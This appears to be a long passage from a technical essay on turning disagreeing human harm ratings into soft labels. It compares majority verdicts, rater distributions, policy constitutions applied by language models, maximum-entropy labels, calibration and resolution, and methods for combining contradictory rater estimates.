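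When Tao and colleagues fitted a more flexible adjustment, with a full matrix of parameters, to majority verdicts, it usually did slightly worse than temperature scaling. When they fitted the same adjustment to the rater distribution, its error was 55% to 87% lower than that of temperature scaling fitted to majority verdicts. They also tried softening the majority verdicts by the model's average uncertainty, which requires no individual ratings. This reduced the error by 9% to 77%, depending on the data.

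The skin-disease results are weaker evidence because the simulated raters' mistakes depended only on the diagnosis, so they were as likely to disagree about a textbook melanoma as about a borderline one.

None of the four datasets involves harm, but the Instagram comments do. Bisharat and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they learned from majority verdicts or from the distribution of five ratings. The models' F1 scores against the majority were almost the same, at 0.685 and 0.696, but their average squared distance from the raters' distribution was 0.294 for the model that learned from majority verdicts and 0.155 for the other. A developer who measured only agreement with the majority would hardly have noticed the difference. Temperature scaling on majority verdicts helped here too, reducing the 0.294 to 0.182.

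The most surprising result is in the last column of Tao and colleagues' results, where one rating per item worked about as well as the full distribution. This happens because temperature scaling estimates a single number from all the items together, which on CIFAR-10H meant 5,000 photographs. One random rating is a very noisy guide to how people see a particular photograph, but the noise averages out over thousands of them. The errors in majority verdicts don't average out, because they are always in the same direction. Bisharat and colleagues found the same thing with a 12-parameter adjustment, which fitted equally well with one rating per comment or five.

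So a developer with a trained model and a limited budget may do better to collect one rating on each of many responses than many ratings on a few. But one rating isn't enough to build a soft label for a response, because a single "unsafe" is compatible with almost any nonzero share of the population judging the response unsafe.

### Is the distribution of ratings the truth?

With the majority verdict set aside, the main dispute is whether a harm label should be calibrated to the population share or to the written policy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their ratings is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". It names safety among the contested tasks for which developers should collect several ratings per item by default.

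Its evidence comes from small classifiers trained on either majority verdicts or full distributions of ratings to judge sentence pairs, rate politeness and identify ambiguous photographs. Training on full distributions raised accuracy against the majority from 51.8% to 55.3% on sentence pairs and left it about the same on the other two tasks. It also reduced the relative entropy between the raters' distribution and the model's by 13% on sentence pairs, 16% on politeness and 32% on photographs. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but these figures average about 20%. The models' uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely when they were trained on full distributions.

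These are good reasons to train on distributions if the aim is to predict what people will say. They don't show that the distribution is the truth, because measuring error as distance from the distribution makes sense only if you already believe that it is. Even if all the disagreement is legitimate, a vote share from the six or seven ratings per politeness item is a noisy estimate of the population share.

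Berlin and Swanda (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They work on AI security at Cisco, where several products depend on the same labels. In their view, raters disagree largely because a typical harm category is defined in one or two sentences, which leaves everyone to settle the hard cases by intuition. They instead write a "constitution" for each category, with decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Since people can't keep that much detail in mind, a language model applies the document to each conversation.

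To test this, they gave the same constitutions to three people and three language models, and counted how often each trio disagreed about whether the user intended harm in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Category | Split verdicts per 1,000, people | Split verdicts per 1,000, models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
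| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda then examined the 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed. People had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also counting it as non-violent crime. They had also reacted to alarming wording, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the rules. If mistakes like these produce a 40% "unsafe" share, a label calibrated to the raters will reproduce the mistakes.

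However, three models could agree and still be wrong because they share a bias, as Berlin and Swanda acknowledge. The correct verdict also depends on which policy applies. For non-violent crime, the definitions they compared, including four published ones, led to conflicting verdicts on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations.

Someone also has to choose the rules. When Berlin and Swanda's source documents contradicted each other, for example on whether criticizing a public figure's work counts as harassment, their team debated the question and recorded a ruling. A company is entitled to do this, but the ruling doesn't show that people who would have decided otherwise misunderstood something. Oesterling and colleagues similarly argue that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing whose values take precedence. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the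 chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. A company can write a policy that settles which answer it wants, but to do so it has to side with one of the groups.

Even very detailed policies leave some cases open. In the best case, the constitutions cut disagreement between two models by a factor of 57, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Yet the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times. Most of the disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand were ambiguous cases in which each model relied on a different part of the same document. A person could decide them only by using their own view of how suspicious to be of users.

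A central question is how much raters would still disagree if they had better instructions. The raters in Bisharat and colleagues' study had a written rubric with an example for each level of severity, but all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that severity is subjective. Berlin and Swanda could reply that a few examples are far less detailed than a 300-line policy. Having people and models rate the same comments under such a policy would help decide between these explanations.

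For now, the target should probably depend on how the label will be used. A developer who enforces a policy needs to know what the policy requires, while one who wants to predict how users will react needs the population share. Maximum entropy fits the second use more naturally, because the average severity that a population would assign to a response can constrain the distribution of that population's ratings but doesn't establish what a policy prohibits.

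### From maximum entropy to calibration

Someone who trusts maximum-entropy labels to be calibrated seems to need an argument like this:

1. The target population has a true distribution of ratings for the response, p.
2. The constraints are true of p.
3. The label p* has the highest entropy of all distributions that satisfy the constraints.
4. The label p* therefore adds no information beyond the constraints.
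5. So the probabilities in p* match the frequencies in the population.

Premise 1 follows from choosing the population share as the target. Premise 2 is an empirical claim and often doubtful, since the mean of ten ratings rarely equals the population mean, but we can grant it here. Premise 3 is a matter of calculation. Premise 4 holds at most relative to the developer's list of categories.

The conclusion still doesn't follow. A label can avoid adding information and be wrong because the missing information matters. The size of the error has a simple formula when the constraints are averages. The relative entropy of p from p* splits into two sums:

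D(p, p*) = Σ p(k) ln p(k) − Σ p(k) ln p*(k).

The first sum is −H(p). The second, with its minus sign, is the expected log loss of the label p* when ratings come from p. Grünwald and Dawid show that this loss equals H(p*) for every distribution that satisfies the constraints, which is the equal-loss property behind the worst-case guarantee. Therefore

D(p, p*) = H(p*) − H(p).

The error is the difference between the entropy of the label and the entropy of the population's actual ratings. It is zero only if those ratings are as spread out as the constraints allow. The argument depends on this extra premise, which nothing in the constraints supports.

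In the earlier example, ten raters gave a response a mean severity of 1, and the maximum-entropy label had an entropy of 1.344 nats. If the raters' vote shares (70% for a score of 0, 10% for 2 and 20% for 4) are exactly right for the whole population, their entropy is 0.802 nats and the label's error is 1.344 − 0.802 = 0.542 nats. Roughly speaking, the probability the label gives to the ratings that occur is 58% of what it should be (e^(−0.542), a geometric average).

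The mean severity is correct because the developer required it to be, but the individual probabilities are wrong. The label's probability of severe harm is 4.8%, while the true share is 20%. A developer who sends every response with at least a 10% chance of severe harm to a specialist would miss this one.

The formula implies that a maximum-entropy label is at least as spread out as the true distribution when its constraints are true. The extra spread can come from moving probability out of the most severe category, as it does here, so a more spread-out label can be less cautious.

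True constraints do bring some guaranteed benefit. *Nonextensive Pythagoras' Theorem* states a more general result for labels that start from a reference distribution m:

D(p, m) = D(p, p*) + D(p*, m).

The label is closer to the true distribution than the reference was, by exactly D(p*, m). With a uniform reference, the gain is 1.609 − 1.344 = 0.265 nats, whatever the true distribution is. So knowing the mean always helps, but the developer can't tell how much error remains without knowing the true distribution's entropy.

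If there are only two categories and the developer knows the true share of "unsafe" ratings, that share determines the whole distribution. Maximum entropy affects the label only when the constraints allow more than one distribution, which is also when its probabilities can be wrong.

### Calibrated labels can still be useless

Calibration concerns groups of responses, so errors on individual ones might cancel out. Suppose a developer has many responses with a true mean severity of 1, and the population would rate them as follows.

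| Share of responses | How the population rates each one |
|---|---|
| 26% | everyone scores 1 |
| 30% | half score 0, half score 2 |
| 25% | two thirds score 0, one third score 3 |
| 19% | three quarters score 0, one quarter score 4 |

All the responses in this set get the same maximum-entropy label. Their combined ratings are 46% for a score of 0, 26% for 1, 15% for 2, 8% for 3 and 5% for 4. This matches the label, so the label is perfectly calibrated for the set even though it is wrong for every response in it.

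The label could be miscalibrated on a different set of responses, even if every response had the same mean rating. If half the responses were of the first kind in the table and half of the last, 12.5% of ratings would be a 4, more than twice the label's probability for that rating. Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of responses, which the constraint on the mean does not determine.

A simpler way to get calibrated labels is to give every item the base rate. In DICES-350, 33% of all ratings are "unsafe", so a developer could label every conversation "33% unsafe". These labels would be calibrated because a randomly chosen rater would rate a randomly chosen conversation "unsafe" 33% of the time. But they wouldn't help the developer decide which conversations to block.

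What they lack is resolution, the ability to separate items whose true distributions differ. The Brier score shows how resolution and calibration combine. For a yes-or-no outcome it can be written as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Resolution is the average squared distance between the base rate and the true rate in each group of items with the same label. Calibration error is the average squared distance between that true rate and the label. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that a similar split exists for log loss and every other scoring rule whose expected value is best only when the forecaster states the true distribution.

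Suppose 10% of the population would call each response in one half of the set unsafe, and 50% would call each response in the other half unsafe. The base rate is 30% and the uncertainty is 0.21.

| Probability of "unsafe" on the labels | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every response | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1700 |
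| 15% and 55% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.1725 |

The slightly miscalibrated labels in the last row are much more useful than the perfectly calibrated base rate. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a starker example with two forecasters. One always states a 50% chance of rain. The other is slightly off when forecasting chances near 50%, but is otherwise almost always certain and correct.

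Developers who report only a calibration error may reward useless labels. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on common calibration measures, always stating the base rate scores at least as well as stating the true probabilities, and can score better. Log loss and the Brier score avoid this problem because they also measure resolution, which is how much the actual rate of harm differs between items given different labels.

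A model can have good calibration and poor resolution at the same time. After Bisharat and colleagues adjusted their model, its predictions were much closer to the raters' distributions on average, but its uncertainty hardly indicated which comments would divide people. Given one contested comment and one clear one, the model was more uncertain about the contested one only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

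Maximum-entropy labels predictably lose resolution because they depend only on the constrained averages, so responses with the same averages get the same label. In the set of responses where the label was perfectly calibrated, its average error was still 0.871 nats per response, all from lost resolution. The developer could separate the responses by adding a constraint, such as the share of people who would give a 4, but would have to estimate that share from the same few ratings.

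## Turning ratings into constraints

The argument from maximum entropy to calibration depends on the constraints being true of the target population. Raters supply only ratings, so the developer has to decide which features of the ratings the label must reproduce. Uffink calls the method for this step the constraint rule, and it largely determines the resulting label.

Each row below is a maximum-entropy label for the ten ratings used earlier (seven 0s, one 2 and two 4s). Only the constraints differ between rows, so the table shows how much the label depends on the choice of constraints.

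| What the developer fixes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of every score | 0.700 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Mean | 0.459 | 0.261 | 0.148 | 0.084 | 0.048 |
| Mean and variance | 0.680 | 0.066 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.195 |
| Share of the most common score | 0.700 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The probability of severe harm ranges from 5% to 20%. The developer can't use the maximum-entropy principle to choose a row, because it applies only after the constraints have been chosen.

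### Fixing every share

If the label must match the share of raters who gave each score, the only possible label is the vote share itself, so maximizing entropy has no effect. The same is true of any exact constraint on a safe/unsafe label.

*Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in an African language, follows this rule. Three annotators answered yes or no for each text, and the soft label is the average of their answers, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The annotators were unanimous on 83.9% of the texts, so the labels for those texts are 0 or 1. A panel of three is even more likely than the earlier panel of five to miss a minority view, so these labels are more certain than three votes justify.

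*Distributions In, Distributions Out* defends the vote share as a far better estimate of the true distribution than any single annotator's vote. That is right, but for a developer who has three votes, the relevant comparison is between the vote share and other ways of using all three.

### Fixing only the mean

Suppose five raters score a response 0 and five score it 4. The mean is 2, so the maximum-entropy label is uniform, with 20% on each score from 0 to 4. A response that all ten raters scored 2 would get the same label.

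*The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) objects to this practice on grounds that a follower of Jaynes should accept. Ten measurements contain information about their variance as well as their average, so constraining only the average violates the principle of using all the available information. Adding a variance constraint gives the two responses different distributions. The split ratings have a variance of 4, the largest possible for a mean of 2 on this scale, and the only distribution that achieves it puts half its probability on 0 and half on 4. The unanimous ratings have a variance of 0, which puts all the probability on 2.

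Adding the variance also improves the label for the ten ratings in the table. Its probability of severe harm rises from 4.8% to 19.5%. If the raters' shares exactly match the population's, the label's error falls from 0.542 to 0.166 nats.

The developer still has to choose how to calculate the variance. *The Art of Probability Assignment* divides the sum of squared deviations by nine rather than ten, the usual correction for a sample of ten. For the split ratings, this gives a variance of 4.44. A distribution with a mean of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 can have a variance of at most 4, so the constraints cannot all hold.

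The same objection applies to adding only the variance, because *The Art of Probability Assignment* notes that the measurements also contain information about higher moments, such as the average cube. On a five-point scale, four moments and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determine the whole distribution, which is again the vote share. A developer who takes "use all the information" literally therefore copies the votes, and one who stops after the mean or the variance needs a reason to do so.

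### Fixing the majority's probability

Label smoothing is a common way to soften hard labels when training a classifier. *MaxSup* (2025) gives the standard definition:

s(k) = (1 − α) y(k) + α/K.

Here y(k) is 1 for the category in the hard label and 0 for the others, K is the number of categories, and α is the smoothing strength. For example, if the categories are "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe", the hard label is "safe" and α = 0.3, the smoothed label gives the three categories probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively.

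The same label comes from maximizing entropy with one constraint, that the majority category has probability c. The entropy of any such label splits into two parts:

H = [−c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)] + (1 − c) × H(rest).

The constraint fixes the part in square brackets. H(rest) is the entropy of how the remaining probability is split among the other K − 1 categories, and it is largest when the split is equal. Each of those categories then gets (1 − c)/(K − 1). If c = 1 − α + α/K, this equals α/K, as in label smoothing. In the example, c is 0.8, so the other two categories get 0.1 each.

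People use label smoothing to make models less overconfident, not because they believe 80% of raters would agree with every hard label. It makes a strange constraint because the developer sets the 80% by choosing α, and it is the same for a unanimous item as for one on which raters split three to two.

The developer could use each item's own majority share instead. In the first table of ratings, three raters called response B safe and two called it unsafe. Fixing "safe" at 0.6 splits the remaining 0.4 equally, so "unsafe" gets 0.2 and "unsure" gets 0.2, even though no rater chose "unsure".

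Entropy can also enter through the training loss. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) derives a confidence penalty that adds the relative entropy of the model's output from the uniform distribution to the loss. Up to a constant, this is the same as subtracting the output's entropy, which favors more spread-out predictions. The penalty changes the model's predictions but not the labels, and it provides no evidence about what raters think of a particular response.

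### Fixing a range

A developer who doubts that three ratings can precisely determine the share of the population that would call a response unsafe might only require the label to lie within a plausible range. Suppose none of three raters calls a response unsafe. If the population share is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3, which drops below 5% when p exceeds 0.632. The developer rules out values above 0.632 and maximizes entropy over the remaining range, from 0 to 0.632.

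If three raters have looked at a response and none has objected, the label is 0.5. With ten raters and no objections, the upper bound and the label both fall to 0.259.

*Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (Friedman, 1973) explains why this happens. Friedman considers ranges because no finite amount of evidence can establish an exact expected value. If the range includes the mean of the uniform distribution, maximum entropy returns the uniform distribution. Otherwise, it returns the distribution whose mean is at the nearest end of the range. So the ratings either have no effect or produce the most extreme label that the developer was prepared to consider. The label can therefore depend heavily on the confidence level. With an 80% bound instead of a 95% one, the label for three "safe" votes would be 0.415.

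If the developer minimizes relative entropy from a base rate that lies within both ranges, the votes have no effect on the labels. For example, if 5% of all past ratings were "unsafe", that rate lies within both ranges, so both labels become 0.05. It would take 59 unanimous "safe" votes to move the label.

"Unsafe" votes also have surprisingly little effect. With a 95% lower bound, one such vote out of three leaves the label at the 5% base rate, and two out of three raise it only to 13.5%. Like a significance test, the rule keeps the label at the base rate until the ratings come close to ruling that rate out.

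Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of "unsafe" of (u + 1)/(n + 2) after u "unsafe" votes from n raters. It follows from treating every possible share of "unsafe" votes as equally likely beforehand and updating on the votes. Someone who trusts the base rate can use the same method with a prior centred on 5%. If the prior counts for as much as ten ratings, the formula becomes (u + 0.5)/(n + 10). The table compares the probabilities of "unsafe" when every rater says "safe".

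| "Safe" votes | Vote share | Range, uniform reference | Range, 5% reference | Laplace's rule | Prior centred on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.451 | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

In the last two columns, every vote affects the estimate. With the prior centred on 5%, two "unsafe" votes out of three give an estimate of 19%. These methods also need assumptions, and Laplace's rule is far too pessimistic if almost all responses are harmless. But the assumptions are about which shares are likely, so a developer can check them against past items.

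### Sample averages and expected values

Most applications of maximum entropy set an expected value equal to the average of the data. Uffink (1996) points out in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that other rules exist and lead to very different probabilities. Van Enk (2014) shows in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* that even the standard teaching example, in which Jaynes gives only the average of a die's rolls, has other solutions.

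Jaynes (1978), in *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*, defended the usual rule with an argument that Uffink finds unsatisfactory. It can be reconstructed for harm ratings as follows. Suppose the label has the maximum-entropy form, with p(k) proportional to e^(−λk), and choose the λ that makes the observed ratings most probable. The log of their probability is

−n ln Z − λ × (sum of the ratings),

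where Z is the total that makes the label's probabilities add up to 1. This is largest when the mean of the label equals the average of the ratings. The result holds for any number of ratings, so it seems to justify the constraint rule even with three raters.

Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, calls Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong", although he is a defender of maximum entropy. The argument assumes that the mean is the relevant quantity, because otherwise the label need not have this form. It also leaves out the prior probability of λ. When Caticha includes the prior, the most probable λ satisfies

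expected value = sample average − (1/n) × d ln p(λ)/dλ.

The correction disappears as n grows, but it can matter for small panels. Suppose the prior for λ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0, which gives a uniform label. If the ratings average 1 on the scale from 0 to 4, the expected severity is 1.15 with three raters, 1.05 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred.

The difference is larger at the end of the scale. If three raters all score a response 0, the usual rule requires a mean of 0, so the label must put 100% on 0. With the prior, the expected severity is 0.41 and the label puts 71% on 0.

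*Maximum entropy method* (2015) views the same error differently, arguing that equating the sample average with the expected value changes the question, and that maximum entropy gives the correct answer to the new question. If someone picks one of the ten ratings at random, its expected value is exactly 1. But the developer already has those ten ratings and wants to know about people who weren't asked. In a coin-tossing test, answers based on sample averages didn't depend on the sample size, so a given proportion of heads led to the same prediction after one toss as after a hundred.

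This is also a problem for the counting argument, which treated every sequence of ten scores with a mean of 1 as equally likely. A reader commenting on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an example from Jaynes's textbook in which a robot that considers every sequence of outcomes equally likely learns nothing about the next outcome from those it observes. Similarly, if every sequence of scores is equally likely, an eleventh rater has a 20% chance of giving each score, whatever the first ten gave. So the counting argument describes a random member of the panel but gives no useful information about the target population.

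Caticha's own approach is to ask what the developer knows about an average before using it as a constraint.

| Is the average known to be relevant? | Is its expected value known? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Use it. The predictions are reliable if no other relevant constraint is missing. |
| Yes | No | Leave the value open and estimate it from data. |
| No | Yes | Use it, but without any guarantee that the predictions will be good. |
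| No | No | Ignore it. |

A developer who has only the ten ratings is in the bottom row. The developer can compute the average of the ratings, of their squares, or of their cubes, but nothing in the data indicates which average to constrain. In Caticha's view, maximum entropy without a constraint gives no answer, rather than a wrong one.

He allows one exception. If the aim is to learn about a particular quantity, its expected value must be relevant. A developer who wants the probability of severe harm should therefore constrain the share of 4s and estimate its value from the ratings. Getting all five probabilities this way requires estimating all five shares.

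That is an ordinary estimation problem. Extending Laplace's rule to five scores adds one imaginary rating to each score and gives probabilities of 0.533, 0.067, 0.133, 0.067 and 0.200 for the example. The calculation doesn't use entropy. I think Caticha's advice leads to this method for harm labels, although his paper is about physics and dice.

### The conflict with Bayesian updating

The constraint rule also matters to a dispute over whether maximum entropy is compatible with Bayesian updating. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised the problem in 1971. A three-point scale scored 0, 1 and 2 is enough to show it.

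Before seeing any ratings, a developer who maximizes entropy gives each of the three scores a probability of 1/3. If the developer then learns that the mean is 1, the middle score's probability stays at 1/3. It drops to 0.268 if the mean is 0.5 or 1.5, and to 0.174 if the mean is 0.25 or 1.75. No mean can raise it above 1/3.

In Bayesian updating, the current probability must equal the average of the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. A probability that can fall but never rise is therefore too high. The initial 1/3 is consistent only if the developer is certain that the mean will be 1. If every mean from 0 to 2 were equally likely, the middle score's probability would have to start at 0.236.

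Tribus and Motroni replied in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* that the result shows consistency with Bayes' theorem. They argued that "the expected value is in the middle" and "there is no reason to favour any value" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that this assumes what is in dispute, because discovering that the expected value is in the middle is different from being ignorant, and only someone who already accepts maximum entropy would treat the two as equivalent.

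Two other critics, Gage and Hestenes, argued that the uniform distribution already implies a mean in the middle. Friedman agreed that it implies an estimate of the mean, but an estimate can be uncertain. A developer can expect a mean of 1 for a new response and still think an average of 0.5 quite likely. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) likewise rejected Hobson's defence of Jaynes and extended the original criticism.

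Caticha's reply is more convincing. Someone who is completely ignorant about a three-sided die doesn't know that its mean matters. If the faces were renumbered so that 1 became 2, 2 became 3 and 3 became 1, the same reasoning would count against a different face. But someone who knows that the mean matters, and lacks only its value, already has a reason to think the middle face less likely than the others, and so should not have started by giving each face a probability of 1/3.

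This removes the contradiction, but the solution is awkward for harm labels. A developer who always constrains the mean of a three-point scale has to believe that no response gets more than a third of its ratings at the middle point. That belief would be false if most raters considered even one response moderately harmful.

Other replies connect the two methods. According to the LessWrong post, a statement about an expected value describes a probability distribution rather than an event, so we can't apply Bayes' theorem to it directly. When the constraint is that some event has a probability of 1, minimizing relative entropy gives the same result as Bayes' theorem. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) treats maximum entropy as a special case of Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours high-entropy distributions.

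Davis (2015), in *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints*, derives the maximum-entropy formula without mentioning entropy. He assumes that one updating method applies to every problem, that it gives the same result whether it works with the full set of possibilities or only with the constrained quantity, and that independent systems can be analysed separately or together. These assumptions lead to the factor e^(−λk). The proof doesn't equate expected values with sample averages, so Uffink's criticism doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, a developer can use it once the mean is known, but can't use it to get that mean from ten ratings.

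The developer can avoid the dispute by updating directly on the individual ratings when they are available. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, warn that replacing Bayesian updating with maximum entropy sometimes gives unacceptable results.

### Treating the constraint as uncertain

Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, keep the maximum-entropy formula but replace the exact mean with a probability distribution over its possible values, such as a bell curve that narrows as the sample grows. Each possible mean has its own maximum-entropy label, so uncertainty about the mean becomes uncertainty about the label.

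According to Cheeseman and Stutz, Jaynes considered this approach but dismissed it as ad hoc, preferring to add the uncertainty as another constraint, on the variance of the mean. Cheeseman and Stutz argue that this can't work, because the constraints in maximum entropy apply to the probabilities of the outcomes, not to the values of other constraints. A constraint on the variance of the ratings is different, because that variance does describe the outcomes.

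For the ten ratings with an average of 1, the standard error of the mean is about 0.54. The label's probability of severe harm is 4.8% if the population mean is 1, 0.9% if it is 0.5, and 11.2% if it is 1.5. Reporting this range is much more honest than reporting 4.8% alone. But two of the ten raters, or 20%, reported severe harm, and the label reaches 20% only if the population mean is 2, nearly two standard errors above the observed average.

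The range misses the vote share because it covers errors in the mean but not the possibility that the mean is the wrong quantity to constrain. Cheeseman and Stutz's method assumes that the set of constraints is complete, and they see no good reason to believe its predictions without a good reason to believe that assumption. In their example of a three-sided die, no amount of uncertainty about the mean can give the middle face a probability above 1/3.

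### When raters state probabilities themselves

Maximum entropy fits more naturally when raters give only some of the probabilities. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Participants named the most probable category and gave its probability. They could do the same for a second category and tick any categories they considered definitely wrong.

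For example, a participant might give "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, which leaves 10% unassigned. Collins and colleagues tried two ways of assigning the rest. The first spreads it evenly over the other eight categories, which get 1.25% each. The second spreads it only over those the participant didn't rule out, so if the participant ruled out the six animals, "airplane" and "ship" get 5% each.

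Each is the maximum-entropy label for the information it uses. The constraints are unusually reliable because the participant stated them as probabilities, so the developer doesn't have to infer an expected value from a small sample. The developer only has to divide up a small amount of probability about which the participant expressed no preference.

The method also needed a rule for participants who assigned the full 100% to one or two categories without ruling out all the others. Collins and colleagues took this to mean that the remaining categories were still possible, and reserved 10% for them. They chose 10% because it worked well on held-out data, not because it follows from maximum entropy.

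They collected 6,200 labels for 1,000 photographs, most of them chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them. They then trained image classifiers on these labels and measured log loss against the votes of about 51 people per photograph. The times are estimates for six participants.

| Information used | Remainder | Log loss | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top category | Spread over all others | 1.320 | 77 seconds |
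| Top category | Spread over those not ruled out | 1.299 | 115 seconds |
| Top two categories | Spread over all others | 1.287 | 154 seconds |
| Top two categories | Spread over those not ruled out | 1.281 | 192 seconds |

Training on the 51 people's own votes gave 1.293, so six people who stated probabilities were about as useful as 51 who each picked a category. The differences within the table are much smaller than the margins of error (0.06 to 0.10), so how Collins and colleagues filled the gap apparently didn't matter much. The 51 votes took less time to collect. At about 1.8 seconds each, they took about 92 seconds in total, less than half the time the six participants needed for the full set of questions.

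For harm ratings, whether to use stated probabilities also depends on what the label is meant to estimate. Collins and colleagues imagine that every rater is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another. They regard the resulting vote share, 100% for the first category, as a loss of information. That is true for a developer who wants to know how confident people are. But if the target is the share of people who would call a response unsafe when asked to choose, and everyone is 51% sure that it is unsafe, then 100% is correct and the average of their stated probabilities is wrong.

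Collins and colleagues partly addressed this by asking participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond. A safety rater could similarly estimate, for example, how many adults out of 100 would call a response a privacy violation. The answers would be guesses about the target population, and raters may interpret 50% differently. Spreading the remaining probability evenly would also make the labels depend on the list of categories again.

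## When the constraints contradict one another

Suppose the developer asks three raters how many adults out of 100 would call a chatbot's response unsafe, and they answer 10, 20 and 90. If each answer becomes a constraint, the label must give "unsafe" a probability of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at the same time. No distribution can do that, so there is no maximum-entropy label.

### Differing votes and contradictory estimates

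A split vote involves no contradiction, though people would describe both split votes and contradictory constraints as raters being in conflict. Two "safe" votes and one "unsafe" vote are possible for any value of p between 0 and 1, where p is the share of the population that would vote "unsafe". The probability of this result is 3p(1 − p)², which is 44% if p is 1/3 and still 24% if p is 0.1. The three votes are observations from one distribution, and the developer can use all of them.

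The three estimates give different values for the same number, so at most one is exactly right. The argument that maximum entropy leads to calibration and the worst-case guarantee both need true constraints, so neither applies here.

Whether the numbers contradict each other depends on what the raters meant. If the first rater meant "I would call this unsafe one time in ten", and the others meant theirs the same way, the three numbers describe three different people and can all be true. The chance that a randomly chosen member of the panel would call the response unsafe is then the average of the three numbers, 0.4.

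A wide split is also a warning sign. *Contradictory predictions* (2019) presents a theorem that two experts are unlikely to give the same event a very low and a very high probability, even if they have different information. A simple version applies to calibrated raters. Suppose every response in a dataset is paired with the verdict of a randomly chosen adult. At most a tenth of the verdicts are "unsafe" among responses that the first rater puts at 10% or less, and at most a tenth are "safe" among those that the third rater puts at 90% or more. Any response in both groups falls into one of those tenths, so the overlap is at most a tenth of the sum of the two groups' sizes. That sum can't exceed the size of the dataset plus the overlap, so the overlap is at most one ninth of the dataset.

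If the two raters split this widely on more than one response in nine, at least one of them is miscalibrated or they are answering different questions. It would be better to find out which than to average their answers.

### Seven repairs

A developer who still needs a label has to loosen the constraints or combine them. One option is to let the label differ from each estimate by up to t. The label must then lie between 0.9 − t and 0.1 + t. The smallest t that allows this is 0.4, which makes the label 0.5. The second rater's estimate doesn't affect this result.

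Research on combining the beliefs of several agents offers other ways to handle the contradiction. *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* (Wilmers, 2015) describes one by the philosopher Jon Williamson. In this case, it allows every value from the lowest estimate to the highest and picks the one with the highest entropy, which is again 0.5. Another method, by Kern-Isberner and Rödder, averages the estimates with weights proportional to the exponential of their entropies. The rater who said 0.2 gets 37% of the weight and the other two get 31% each, so the label is 0.388.

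*Aggregation of not necessarily independent opinions* (Basili and Pratelli, 2013) treats extreme outcomes separately. For ordinary outcomes, it adopts the expert's distribution with the highest entropy. Applied here, the rule for ordinary outcomes gives 0.2.

A more common approach minimizes the total relative entropy between the raters' distributions and the label. Relative entropy isn't symmetric, so the result depends on the direction. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) restates two classical identities that show why. If P1, P2 and P3 are the raters' distributions and q is the label, then

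average of D(Pi, q) = average of D(Pi, A) + D(A, q),

average of D(q, Pi) = D(q, G) − ln c.

A is the arithmetic average of the raters' distributions. G is their geometric average, divided by its total c so that the probabilities sum to 1. Only one term on each right-hand side depends on q. That term is zero when q equals A in the first case and G in the second.

The arithmetic average gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.4. The geometric averages are 0.262 for "unsafe" and 0.416 for "safe", which add up to 0.678, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "unsafe" 0.386. Averaging the raters' log odds also gives 0.386.

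These two labels are close, but they don't have to be. If the first rater had said 0.001 instead of 0.1, the arithmetic average would be 0.367 and the geometric average 0.116. A single estimate of 0 makes the geometric average 0 whatever the other raters say, which is a serious drawback if raters sometimes type "0 out of 100" carelessly.

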